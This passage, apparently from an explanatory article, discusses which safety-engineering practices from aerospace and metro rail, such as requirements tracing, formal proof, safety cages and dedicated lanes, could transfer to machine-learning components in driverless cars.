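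But aerospace had no ready solution to the main difficulty, writing a complete set of requirements. A NASA report that the paper discusses describes this as the hardest challenge for adaptive systems. None of the papers that paired a solution with a particular challenge offered one for specifying requirements.

The workshop participants were more interested in simulation and in a "safety cage", which monitors the network's input and switches to a simpler system without machine learning if the input differs too much from the training data. Simulation also had support in the survey, where 18 of the 49 respondents rated simulated test cases extremely promising.

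The later SMIRK project, which Borg also led, shows a difficulty with such a cage. Its second network rejected many images of a construction worker as unfamiliar. In an emergency braking system, rejecting an image means not braking, which is the wrong response if the object is a person. The specification therefore has to define a safe response to unfamiliar input as well as a way to detect it. For a car without a driver, that response is probably to slow down.

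### What cars could borrow

Tracing requirements in both directions would transfer well to road vehicles, because it depends on discipline rather than a fenced track. For a learned component, the upward links would run from the model and its data to the requirements that justify them, although they couldn't explain individual learned numbers. Independent checking and audits during development would also transfer. An authority that sees the requirements before the car is finished has a better chance of questioning a function like the rolling stop. In the United States, such early review would require a change in the law.

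Formal proof could work for small parts of a car with clear inputs, such as the logic that decides whether the system or the driver is in control. Engineers could prove that, for every sequence of button presses, faults and timeouts, the system never hands over the driving unless the driver has confirmed taking it. They would first have to define what counts as confirmation and when a handover starts, which the new UN rules leave unclear. The proof would not show that a driver who pressed the button is looking at the road.

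Other practices depend on a controlled environment. A metro can usually respond to a fault by stopping, because the signalling keeps the next train away. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit if the drivers behind it don't notice. Metro engineers can also list everything that may legitimately be on the track, whereas a carmaker would have to list everything that might turn up on a road. Applying DO-178C to a pedestrian detector would produce better records and safer conventional code around the neural network, but it wouldn't define what counts as a pedestrian.

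Operators could instead make parts of the road more like a railway. EU rules already cover driverless vehicles on fixed routes between two hubs. If such a route had its own lane, with barriers and controlled crossings, engineers could remove most cut-ins and pedestrians from the specification and prove much more of the rest. But a vehicle that can drive only in a fenced lane is less useful, because it does roughly the same job as a tram.
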